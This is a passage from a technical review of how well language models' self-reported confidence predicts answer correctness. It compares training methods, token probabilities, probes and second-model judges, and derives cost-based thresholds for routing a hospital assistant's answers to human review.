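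Other studies have found worse results for RLCR. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained models on mathematics and found that RLCR lowered accuracy by 2 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by more than 7 on a Llama model, compared with ordinary training. On unfamiliar tasks, the Qwen model's AUROC was only 0.54. In tests by Finlay and colleagues, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by less than a point, but the larger model scored 42.8% on graduate-level science questions, against 59.9% with ordinary training. Both groups were promoting rival methods, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses. Still, a deployer who trains a model this way should check its accuracy on material unlike the training set. Lee and Lee's own method adds a separate rating of the reasoning and avoided most of the loss in accuracy.

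*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler procedure. Just before the model writes its confidence, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner penalises each number by its squared distance from the outcome, weighted by its probability. If an answer is wrong, and the model has a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "20", the penalty is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2², or about 0.58. Training reduces this penalty by shifting probability towards the lower number. The method needs only one answer per question, marked right or wrong.

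Li and colleagues applied ConfTuner to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over five datasets, the ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen. The AUROC improved by up to 14.4% over the best competing method. They also used it to calibrate answers from GPT-4o, a closed model, so a deployer may not need the weights of the model that writes the answers.

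The case for training a model to rate its own answers is strongest for a hospital that runs a small open model on its own machines, perhaps for privacy. Without this training, the small model's ratings in Damani and colleagues' study were little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54.

### Getting a score without asking

A deployer can also estimate confidence without a self-report. The method that needs the least computation uses token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence in four models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.62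 to 0.80, and stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68.

The advantage of token probabilities over stated confidence largely disappears in reasoning models. These models have usually chosen an answer before they finish reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer get probabilities near 100% whether or not it is right. In Kumaran's tests of reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Token probabilities are also harder to use for free text, where a model can word the same answer in many ways, and some providers, including Anthropic for its Claude models, don't release them.

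Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This works with any model, but five samples cost five times as much as one answer. Lee and Lee note that the results can also vary with the prompts used to produce the samples. If the model has learned a wrong dose, all five samples may repeat it. Li and colleagues tested a related method that averages the stated confidence from three samples. This tripled the cost but did not improve Llama's ECE, which stayed at 0.28.

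The most accurate methods use the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its next word. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. In Kale's tests on five open models, probes that read the state after answering beat the model's stated confidence by 15 points of AUROC on logic questions and 7 on mathematics, with factual questions in between. Kale also trained a predictor to estimate the later probe's output from the state before answering. On logic questions it reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary early probe and 0.72 for the late one, and it needs no more computation than reading the question. A few hundred examples were enough to train it, but it didn't transfer reliably between factual, logical and mathematical questions, so a hospital would need separate training examples for each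 kind of query.

A larger version of the same idea uses a second full-sized model to read the question and answer and output a score. Researchers disagree about whether this beats trained self-reports. Damani and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than RLCR. In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it did better, by 16 points of AUROC on familiar tasks and 8 on unfamiliar ones. They attribute the earlier results to training the second model for too long, until it began to memorise its examples. In their own runs, longer training raised its Brier score on unfamiliar tasks from 0.184 to 0.258 (lower is better). Their explanation is convincing because they measured the decline as training continued, but it also means that the method is easy to get wrong.

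| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per query | Accuracy compared with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rating | Text only | One short reply | – |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | Almost none | Better without reasoning, mixed with it |
| Agreement between samples | Text only | One full answer per sample | Averaging ratings from three samples barely improved calibration (Li and colleagues) |
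| Probe of hidden states | Model weights, marked answers | Very little | 7 to 15 points of AUROC better (Kale) |
| Second model | A trainable model, marked answers | A run of the second model | 8 to 16 points better than RLCR (Xu and colleagues) |

The main advantage of self-reports is therefore that they work with any model that accepts a prompt, including reasoning models whose providers reveal nothing but the responses. A deployer who has the weights and some graded answers should at least try a probe.

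### Confidence as commitment

Kumaran's main finding raises a more basic doubt about stated confidence. In the first stage of the experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told about the second stage. In the second, the model was shown its answer and chose between sending it to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". This design made it possible to test how well the ratings predicted both whether an answer was right and whether the model would choose to send it.

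The ratings predicted the model's decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across eight models, four datasets and several versions of the prompts. The gap was about as large in reasoning models as in the others. Token probabilities predicted the decision and correctness almost equally well.

Such a gap could arise if the rating is just a noisy estimate of correctness and the model withholds every answer it rates below some cut-off. The rating would then predict the decision almost perfectly and correctness only moderately. To test this, Kumaran removed from the ratings everything that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a separate readiness to commit to an answer. The test doesn't quite rule out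 the noisy-estimate explanation, because a random error in the model's internal estimate could affect both the rating and the later decision and produce the same pattern.

Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. In Gemma 4, an open model from Google, a probe of the hidden state just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, even before the prompt had mentioned that choice. A probe at the same point for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. When Kumaran shifted the hidden state along a direction linked to low stated confidence but not to token probabilities, the model withheld more answers.

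For routing, it makes little difference which explanation is right. A threshold on stated confidence accepts the answers that the model rates highly, and some of them will be wrong. If the model has learned an outdated dose, it may rate its answer 9, and the router will then send that answer to the nurse. A second prompt, such as "Would you show this answer to a nurse?", would add little protection because the reply would depend on much the same internal state as the rating. An independent check has to come from another source, such as token probabilities, another model or a drug reference.

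The ratings still have some value, because in every test the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Kumaran studied only confidence ratings. Ratings of effort and ability may follow correctness more closely, which would fit their better results in the comparison by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, but nobody in these studies ran the two-stage test on them.

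### Rewording the prompt

If a small change in wording moved the ratings a lot, a threshold set for one prompt would not work for the next. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, on eleven models and four sets of factual questions. They reworded the prompt, kept the cases where the answer's meaning stayed the same, and measured how much the confidence varied. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation. A question with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% under three wordings would score 0.96.

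Most methods scored high. Bhattacharyya and colleagues likewise found that their ratings held up when they replaced the numbers with words or asked for one rating at a time. But even small shifts can matter if many ratings are close to the threshold. In the example above, a router with an 85% threshold would release the answer under two of the wordings and defer it under the third.

A poorly chosen scale can do more damage than poor wording. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on a set of hard multiple-choice questions, more than 98% of the replies were 100, so no threshold could have separated those answers. On a scale of ten labelled levels, the same model's ratings varied enough to analyse. A deployer should therefore check how the ratings are distributed before using them.

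Steady ratings can also be a bad sign. Xia and colleagues found that most of the methods also responded too little when the answer's meaning changed. If a model gives a starting dose of 500 mg in one run and 5,000 mg in another, and rates both 9, its ratings are stable but no use to the nurse. A deployer can check for this by replacing some of the model's answers with wrong ones and asking for the rating again. If the ratings barely fall, they mostly reflect the question rather than the answer, and the software shouldn't use them to decide which answers to release.

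## Testing whether self-reports work better on factual queries

The policy assumes that a model's self-reports deserve more trust on factual queries than on reasoning-heavy ones. If that is wrong, a lower threshold for factual queries accepts answers without good reason to trust them. Studies disagree about this assumption, partly because some measure calibration and others measure discrimination, which can give opposite results for the same model.

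### Evidence for the premise

The main support comes from the study behind the proposal. Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated how well twelve language models' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones in each task category. They then analysed those AUROCs with a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. They included a term for difficulty (standard or hard) and gave each language model its own baseline, so that one with unusually good ratings on everything couldn't distort the comparison. They ran the analysis once for each of their five labelling schemes.

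The category made a significant difference under every scheme, but only the schemes based on knowledge type, dual-process theory and reasoning type bear directly on the premise. Under all three, failures were easier to predict on the factual side. The scheme based on answer determinism showed only that tasks with one right answer are more predictable than matters of judgement. The three relevant schemes sort the same 38 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be.

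Difficulty had no significant effect on AUROC overall, which counts against the idea that self-reports worked better on factual tasks only because those tasks were easier. Among reasoning tasks alone, failures were easier to predict on easier tasks, but the type of reasoning, such as causal or mathematical, made no difference. A model's self-report may therefore deserve more trust on a simple unit conversion than on a treatment plan, even though a router would label both as reasoning-heavy.

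The main text gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so a deployer can't tell whether the gap is 2 points of AUROC or 20. Combining all seven ratings helped more on reasoning tasks than on retrieval tasks, so the gap is probably smaller for a deployer who can use graded answers to learn how to combine them.

Their experiment on declining to answer gives a better idea of the size of the difference between tasks, because we can calculate from the results for each task what share of its right answers and what share of its wrong answers a model withheld. The table compares obscure factual questions with expert-level mathematics from Humanity's Last Exam for the three models that declined often on both. The models had reflected on confidence, effort and ability.

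| Model | Facts: wrong answers withheld | Facts: right answers withheld | Maths: wrong answers withheld | Maths: right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | 68% | 9% | 28% | 15% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 21% | 47% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 28% | 39% | 11% |

All three models separated right answers from wrong ones much better on the factual questions. In mathematics, Claude withheld its right answers more often than its wrong ones, but it got only 4% of the questions right, so the 75% comes from very few answers. The factual questions were hard too, since each model got only about 22% of them right. The main weaknesses are that the evidence covers only one factual task and that the models decided before answering rather than rating a finished answer.

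*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions. The models were well calibrated on ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (academic and professional exams), where they got over 90% of the answers right. They were poorly calibrated on graduate-level science, on questions with hidden intermediate steps, and on SimpleQA, where every model got less than 40% right. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, such as who received a certain award in 2010, so it is the clearest test of retrieval among the five. These results don't fit well with the paper's introduction, which appears to support the premise too by saying that reasoning models are well calibrated on knowledge retrieval and poorly calibrated on questions that require expertise.

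Accuracy explains these results better than task type. For each model, the ECE rose as accuracy fell, with correlations between −0.69 for Claude and −1 for Gemini. A model that always states 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.02 on the school science questions if it got 92% of them right, and 0.52 on the obscure facts if it got 38% right. Its AUROC would be 0.5 on both. Mei and colleagues measured only calibration, so their results don't show whether the ratings ranked answers better on one type of question than on another.

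A small study of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash found that stated confidence was a useful warning sign on question answering but almost useless on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Its author trusts this difference more than the exact figures. The study compares answering questions with carrying out long tasks, which is not quite the policy's distinction between factual and reasoning-heavy queries. Both categories in the study include reasoning, since one of the question sets, GSM8K, consists of mathematical word problems.

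Results from coding agents also give reason to distrust self-reports on long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex judged completed attempts at 100 software tasks. They predicted a 73% success rate, but only 35% succeeded. This is a large calibration error, though agents this overconfident could still be good at ranking their successful attempts above their failed ones.

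### Evidence against it

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found the opposite. They tested 80 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They counted mathematics, physics, biology and health as reasoning subjects, and law, philosophy, history and psychology as knowledge subjects. The average AUROC was over 10% higher on the reasoning subjects.

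A separate model, Llama 4 Maverick, produced the scores behind that figure by reading each answer and rating how uncertain it sounded, based on words such as "probably" and "might". The scores therefore aren't self-reports in the policy's sense. This method can overrate weak models. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the judge tended to score their malformed replies as uncertain. Many of those replies were wrong, so the models got a good AUROC that had little to do with their ability to assess themselves.

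However, Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for stated numbers and token probabilities, so the judge can't be the whole explanation. A few unusual models are also unlikely to have produced the result, since the study covered 80 models from many companies. The conflicting result from the newer study of twelve models isn't enough reason for a deployer to dismiss it.

### How both findings can hold

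*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) measured both properties in the same models, on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics questions and 400 logic puzzles. The table shows the results for confidence stated after answering, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.194 ± 0.021 | 0.606 ± 0.051 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.315 ± 0.045 | 0.751 ± 0.048 |
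| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.286 ± 0.041 | 0.690 ± 0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.077 ± 0.024 | 0.703 ± 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.108 ± 0.064 | 0.791 ± 0.085 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.472 ± 0.053 | 0.695 ± 0.049 |

GPT-5.4's confidence was closer to its accuracy on trivia than on mathematics, but it ranked right answers above wrong ones better on mathematics. The difference in AUROC is 0.145, too large to attribute to chance. Claude shows the same pattern, but its difference of 0.088 could be chance. On logic, Claude's confidence ranked its answers about as well as on trivia, but its ECE was six times as high. The ECE results alone support Bhattacharyya and colleagues, while the AUROC comparison between trivia and mathematics supports Tao and colleagues.

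Kale's analysis of errors suggests why models may rank trivia answers poorly. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by cause. The model's average confidence was highest for made-up facts, at 84% before answering and 76% afterwards, and lowest for faulty reasoning. A long derivation may contain signs of error that the model can detect when it rates itself, while an invented date looks much like a real one.

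The mathematics AUROCs may be too high, though. Kale capped responses at 450 tokens, which is short for a mathematical derivation. If the cap cut off some solutions before they reached an answer, the model could have rated them low because they were unfinished.

How well the policy works depends on the combined effect of a higher AUROC on reasoning and a higher share of right answers on facts. Suppose a model answers 100 queries of each type and rates its confidence in each answer as high or low, and the software accepts the answers rated high.

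| | Factual | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Right answers rated high | 54 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Wrong answers rated high | 4 of 10 | 15 of 50 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Selective accuracy | 54 of 58 (93%) | 40 of 55 (73%) |

The ratings are more informative on the reasoning-heavy queries, but the accepted factual answers are still much more reliable because most factual answers were already right. A deployer could therefore be right to accept highly rated factual answers but wrong about why they are reliable. The ratings raise factual accuracy only from 90% to 93%. The software defers 42 factual queries to catch six errors, compared with 45 reasoning-heavy queries to catch 35.

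A deployer whose own figures look like these can still release factual answers with less review, but the self-report adds little protection. The money for 42 reviews might be better spent checking every dose against a drug reference.

### Other explanations for the conflict

The studies also define their groups differently. Tao and colleagues count health as reasoning and law as knowledge, but many exam questions on health require only recall, while many of the law questions in MMLU-Pro describe a dispute and ask how a legal rule applies to it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted tasks by whether a model would fail because it lacked a fact or because it reasoned badly. By that test, much of law would count as reasoning and much of health as factual. Reclassifying them might shrink or even reverse the gap that Tao and colleagues found, but checking this would require labels for the individual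 questions.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on several kinds of questions, so their results help check whether self-reports work better on factual ones. The table gives the range of AUROCs for six open reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters.

| Questions | Format | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Free text | 0.76–0.81 |
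| NonambigQA (factual questions with one clear answer) | Free text | 0.72–0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | Multiple choice | 0.78–0.87 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | Multiple choice | 0.65–0.69 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate level), mathematics | Multiple choice | 0.63–0.68 |
| SuperGPQA, other subjects | Multiple choice | 0.54–0.59 |

Changing the datasets can reverse the conclusion about whether self-reports work better on factual queries. Self-reports work much better on mathematics than on the other subjects in MMLU-Pro, as Tao and colleagues would predict, but they also work much better on factual trivia questions than on SuperGPQA, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues would predict.

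Question format explains part of this. If a model calculates an answer of 42 and 42 isn't among the options, it has evidence of a mistake. Yoon and colleagues found that models without extended reasoning tended to state 95% confidence when their answer appeared among the options. When it didn't, they picked the closest option and stated 85%. Those two values alone can produce a good AUROC. Checking for a match probably helps most in mathematics, where a model can calculate a number without using the options. In law, the options may suggest the answer.

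A nurse who types a question gives the model no such hint, so AUROCs from multiple-choice mathematics probably overestimate performance on free-text queries. But format can't be the only explanation for the better results on mathematics, because Kale's mathematics questions were open-ended and GPT-5.4 still ranked its correct answers above its incorrect ones more reliably there than on trivia.

Difficulty seems to matter more. Moving from MMLU-Pro mathematics to the harder SuperGPQA mathematics lowered each model's AUROC by 13 to 21 points. Moving from TriviaQA to NonambigQA lowered accuracy by 23 to 27 points but AUROC by only 2 to 6. This fits the mixed-effects analysis, in which difficulty mattered within reasoning tasks but not across all tasks.

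The evidence most plausibly suggests that self-reports work well on easy calculations, moderately well on ordinary facts, and poorly on hard problems. If so, whether they work better on factual questions than on reasoning questions depends on how hard the reasoning questions are. The treatment query for a patient with three illnesses is hard, so self-reports probably work poorly on it. Kale's mathematics results don't quite fit this pattern, unless the cap on response length inflated them.

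The age of the models doesn't explain the conflict. Tao and colleagues tested models from May 2025 or earlier, and most of the models that Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested came out later, so self-assessment on facts might have improved in between. But the mathematics results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are newer than the GPT and Claude models that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used, agree with Tao and colleagues' findings.

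### Self-reports on clinical, financial and legal questions

Trivia and puzzles are very different from the queries that the policy would defer. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, RMCB, with questions closer to those queries. It contains 347,496 answers from six open reasoning models, with 4 billion to 33 billion parameters, to clinical, financial, legal, mathematical and general questions. The paper compares more than ten ways of predicting whether an answer is right.

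None of the methods did well. The highest AUROC, 0.672, came from a text classifier that read the model's full reasoning. The classifier was trained on graded answers to thousands of other questions, so a deployer who only asks the model for a rating can't get even this result.

The models' own stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.603 and an ECE of 0.279, the worst calibration among the main methods compared. It flagged only 14% of the wrong answers. With self-reports like these, a deployer who lets the model release treatment plans it rates highly would have little assurance that those plans were correct. A hospital that runs a small open model on its own machines should send treatment-planning queries straight to a physician.

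RMCB doesn't test the premise directly, because it has no set of simple factual questions for comparison. Its medical results are also hard to interpret, since many of the questions in MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams, test recall rather than clinical judgement. Nearly all the methods were badly calibrated on MedMCQA, and answers with high confidence scores were hardly more likely to be right than answers with low ones. This gives as much reason to distrust the scores on medical facts as on medical reasoning.

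Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-nano, to grade the open-ended answers. Grading errors tend to pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so the true figures may be a little higher. The large commercial models that many hospitals use may also do better than models of this size.

### Whether reasoning models rate themselves better

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure, including ECE and AUROC.

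The improvement extended to factual questions, where long reasoning hardly changes accuracy. For GLM-4, an open Chinese model, the reasoning version raised AUROC on trivia from 0.675 to 0.777 but accuracy by only one point. On NonambigQA, AUROC rose by 8 points even though accuracy fell by 7. A deployer who relies on self-reports therefore has a reason to turn on reasoning for factual queries too, if the extra cost and delay are acceptable.

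To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of one model and asked it for a new answer and confidence rating. When they removed the passages where the model considers alternatives or goes back on a step, the AUROC on trivia fell from 0.782 to 0.734 and the ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, while accuracy stayed almost the same. Removing the part where the model explicitly discusses its confidence worsened the ratings much less. Telling a model to reflect on its confidence may therefore help less than letting it test alternative answers.

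Longer reasoning isn't always better. Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning after they would have stopped and found no reliable gain. Mei and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini from low to high. On graduate-level science, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and the ECE fell by 5.5, but on SimpleQA accuracy barely improved and the ECE rose. The extra effort also made o3-mini more confident on questions it got wrong at every effort level. When a model lacks a fact, longer reasoning may only raise its confidence in a guess.

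Mei and colleagues also had a fresh copy of the model look for flaws in the reasoning and then rate the answer. This made DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA, but it made Claude more overconfident. A deployer should test this check on the model it will use.

These findings are consistent with the poor results from RMCB. A reasoning model can be better than an ordinary one at judging its own answers and still be bad at it, as the AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.59 on the non-mathematical SuperGPQA questions show.

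### A test on the deployer's own queries

Whether self-reports work better on factual queries depends on the model, the difficulty of the queries and the measure, so a deployer has to test this on its own traffic. It should take a random sample of each query type, as labeled by the router, because the policy will act on those labels. An expert then marks each answer as right or wrong without seeing the model's confidence rating. For each type, the deployer calculates accuracy, AUROC and ECE, with an uncertainty interval for each. For ECE, it can treat a rating of 9 out of 10 as 90%.

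Testing whether self-reports work better on factual queries requires separate results for each question type. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested several kinds of confidence scores for a model with 2 billion parameters. Reading-comprehension questions made up 98.5% of their test answers, so the pooled results mostly reflect performance on those questions. The method that ranked answers best overall, a probe of the model's hidden state, had an AUROC of only 0.62 (interval 0.53 to 0.70) on the 164 questions about common misconceptions. Another method scored 0.66 (0.58 to 0.73) on the same questions, but the intervals overlap too much to show which method is better.

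The same study shows why ECE alone isn't enough to judge a confidence measure. The model's self-report had an ECE of 0.07, among the lowest of all the methods, but it ranked answers hardly better than chance. It took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers, so no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones well.

The intervals on AUROC are wider than many people expect. Suppose an expert marks 250 factual answers, of which 200 are right and 50 are wrong, and the AUROC is 0.70. A standard formula gives the variance of that estimate:

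variance = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*r* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*w* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*r* × *w*)

Here *A* is the AUROC, *r* the number of right answers and *w* the number of wrong ones. *Q*₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen right answers both have higher ratings than one wrong answer. *Q*₂ is the chance that one right answer has a higher rating than two randomly chosen wrong ones. If the ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, both are about 0.557 when the AUROC is 0.70, and subtracting *A*² (0.49) leaves 0.067. The variance is then:

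(0.21 + 199 × 0.067 + 49 × 0.067) / 10,000 ≈ 0.00168

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.041, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The true AUROC could plausibly be from about 0.62 to 0.78. The ratings would not be much use at 0.62 but would be quite good at 0.78.

The shortage of wrong answers causes most of this uncertainty. Marking 2,000 right answers instead of 200 narrows the interval only from ±0.08 to about ±0.07, while raising the number of wrong answers from 50 to 200 narrows it to ±0.05. Finding enough wrong answers takes a lot of marking for factual queries because models usually get them right. At 96% accuracy, the expert would have to mark about 1,250 answers to find 50 errors.

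If the AUROC for each type is uncertain by 0.08, the difference between them is uncertain by about 0.11, so a measured gap of 0.05 would be almost no evidence of a real difference. Detecting a gap that small would take roughly 400 right and 400 wrong answers of each type.

A small sample also inflates the ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 250 answers that fall evenly into ten groups, and about 80% of each group should be right. With 25 answers per group, the observed share will be off by about 6 points on average through chance alone, so the ECE will be about 0.06 instead of zero. The deployer should use fewer, larger groups to reduce this error. The deployer should also use the same number of answers for both query types, because otherwise the type with fewer answers will look worse calibrated just because its sample is smaller.

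The simplest way to get an interval for the ECE, or for the difference between two AUROCs, is to draw a new sample of the same size from the marked answers, with replacement, and repeat the calculation. After 2,000 repeats, the number Kale used, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. The software should draw near-duplicate questions as a group, because thirty versions of the metformin question contain little more information than one.

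If the interval for the difference in AUROC includes zero, the test hasn't shown that self-reports rank right answers above wrong ones any better on factual queries than on reasoning-heavy ones. The deployer may still be justified in setting a lower threshold for factual queries, but only if, among its marked answers, factual ones are right more often than reasoning-heavy ones with the same rating.

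## Setting thresholds and deciding who applies them

The deployer can use a test on marked answers to find out how often answers with a given rating are right. To set a threshold, the deployer also has to know how much harm a wrong answer does, how much time and money a review takes, and how much a review helps. Either the model or the software then has to apply the threshold.

### The rule for answering or abstaining

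The simplest case has no reviewer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns this much on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*)λ

Answering is worthwhile if the result is at least zero, which means that:

*p* ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Answer if the chance of being right is at least |
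|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The type of query affects the decision only indirectly, by changing *p* or the harm an error would do.

Training can build a threshold into a model without anyone choosing it. TruthRL, a method for teaching models to abstain, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the best confidence threshold at 50%, because the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (λ = 1). If a hospital judges that a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right dose does good, it needs a threshold of 90%. A model that had learned the 50% rule perfectly would answer too many of the hospital's queries.

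### Adding a reviewer

A routing policy sends withheld answers to a person, whose time costs money and who can also make mistakes. Let *L* be the loss from an error and *c* the cost of a review. The reviewer corrects a share *q* of the wrong answers and makes a share *r* of the right ones wrong, and each new error also causes a loss of *L*.

Accepting an answer costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Sending it to review costs:

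*c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*L* + *prL*

The three terms are the review itself, the errors the reviewer misses and the right answers the reviewer spoils. The software should accept the answer when accepting costs no more than reviewing, which simplifies to:

(1 − *p*)*qL* − *prL* ≤ *c*

The left side is the harm that a review prevents minus the harm that it causes. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

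*p* ≥ (*q* − *c*/*L*)/(*q* + *r*)

For a perfect reviewer, *q* is 1 and *r* is 0, so the threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 10, the software should accept answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. The abstention rule is the special case in which *c* is 1 and *L* is 1 + λ.

A weaker reviewer lowers the threshold because review helps less, not because the model is more trustworthy. With the same costs, a reviewer who corrects 80% of the errors and changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones lowers it to about 82%. If the reviewer corrects less than 10% of the errors, review is never worth its cost.

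These thresholds are probabilities, but the model gives ratings. In the made-up figures from earlier, a rating of 9 meant a 96% chance of being right on a factual query but only 75% on a reasoning-heavy one. A probability threshold of 90% therefore corresponds to a different rating threshold for each type of query.

Costs also vary within each task type. *UtilityBench* (2026) notes that making decisions from confidence requires specifying what each outcome costs, and that existing ways of scoring abstention don't settle what to do when those costs differ between inputs. A deployer could sort queries into a few bands by how much harm an error would do. If a perfect reviewer costs 10 per query and an error costs 20, 100 or 1,000 depending on the band, the confidence thresholds for accepting an answer are 50%, 90% and 99%.

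### An example with 1,000 queries

Suppose the hospital's assistant gets 70 of 700 factual queries and 60 of 300 reasoning-heavy queries wrong. An error costs 100, a review costs 10, and the reviewer makes no mistakes. The software flags any answer whose self-reported rating falls below the threshold for its type.

| Group | Queries | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, flagged | 105 | 42 | 40% |
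| Factual, not flagged | 595 | 28 | 4.7% |
| Reasoning-heavy, flagged | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| Reasoning-heavy, not flagged | 180 | 24 | 13.3% |

The example assumes, as the policy does, that self-reports work better on factual queries. The flags mark 60% of the errors of each type, but they also mark 35% of the correct reasoning-heavy answers and only 10% of the correct factual ones. When used to rank answers, the flags have an AUROC of 0.75 on factual queries and about 0.63 on reasoning-heavy ones.

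The next table compares five policies, first with an error cost of 100 and then with 50.

| Policy | Reviews | Errors released | Total cost, *L* = 100 | Total cost, *L* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 130 | 13,000 | 6,500 |
| Defer all reasoning-heavy queries, accept all factual ones | 300 | 70 | 10,000 | 6,500 |
| Defer flagged queries of both types | 225 | 52 | 7,450 | 4,850 |
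| Defer all reasoning-heavy queries and flagged factual ones | 405 | 28 | 6,850 | 5,450 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

When an error costs 100, routing by task type alone, without using the ratings, costs the same as reviewing everything. One factual answer in ten is wrong, so accepting a factual answer without review costs 10 on average, the same as a review.

The rule identifies the policy that costs least. A threshold of 90% means reviewing any group in which more than 10% of the answers are wrong, which is every group except the unflagged factual queries. When an error costs 50, the threshold drops to 80%. The unflagged reasoning-heavy queries, with an error rate of 13.3%, then no longer justify a review, so the third and fourth policies swap places in the cost ranking. The two policies cost the same when *L* is 75, because 13.3% of 75 is 10, the cost of a review.

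Worse ratings strengthen the case for deferring every reasoning-heavy query. If the ratings on those queries carried no information, the 120 flagged ones would be a random sample and would contain 24 errors instead of 36. With *L* at 100, the cost of deferring flagged queries of both types would then rise from 7,450 to 8,650. Deferring all the reasoning-heavy queries and the flagged factual ones would still cost 6,850, since that policy doesn't use the reasoning ratings. But uninformative ratings alone don't justify deferring every reasoning-heavy query. With *L* at 50, the two policies tie at 5,450, because one reasoning-heavy answer in five is wrong and reviewing a random one saves, on average, only as much as the review costs.

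Bhattacharyya and colleagues would give factual queries more autonomy because failures on them are more predictable, but predictable failures can still be common. In the example, the model's self-ratings on factual queries are fairly good, yet accepting every factual answer would release 70 errors, more than the reasoning-heavy queries contain in total. The ratings are useful because they pick out 105 answers to review, which costs 1,050 and prevents errors worth 4,200. Good self-ratings on facts are therefore a reason to trust the ratings, including the low ones, rather than to accept every factual answer.

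In practice, a deployer would only have estimates of these error rates. If the 13.3% came from marking 180 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 19%, a range that includes the 10% limit. Reviewing all 180 queries would waste a net 180 if the true rate is 9%, whereas accepting them all would waste a net 1,620 if it is 19%. A deployer in doubt should therefore review this group until it has marked more answers.

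The conclusion also depends on how strong the reviewer is. With the weaker reviewer described earlier, the threshold is 82%, so the software should accept the unflagged reasoning-heavy answers even when an error costs 100.

### Scoring ratings without a fixed cost

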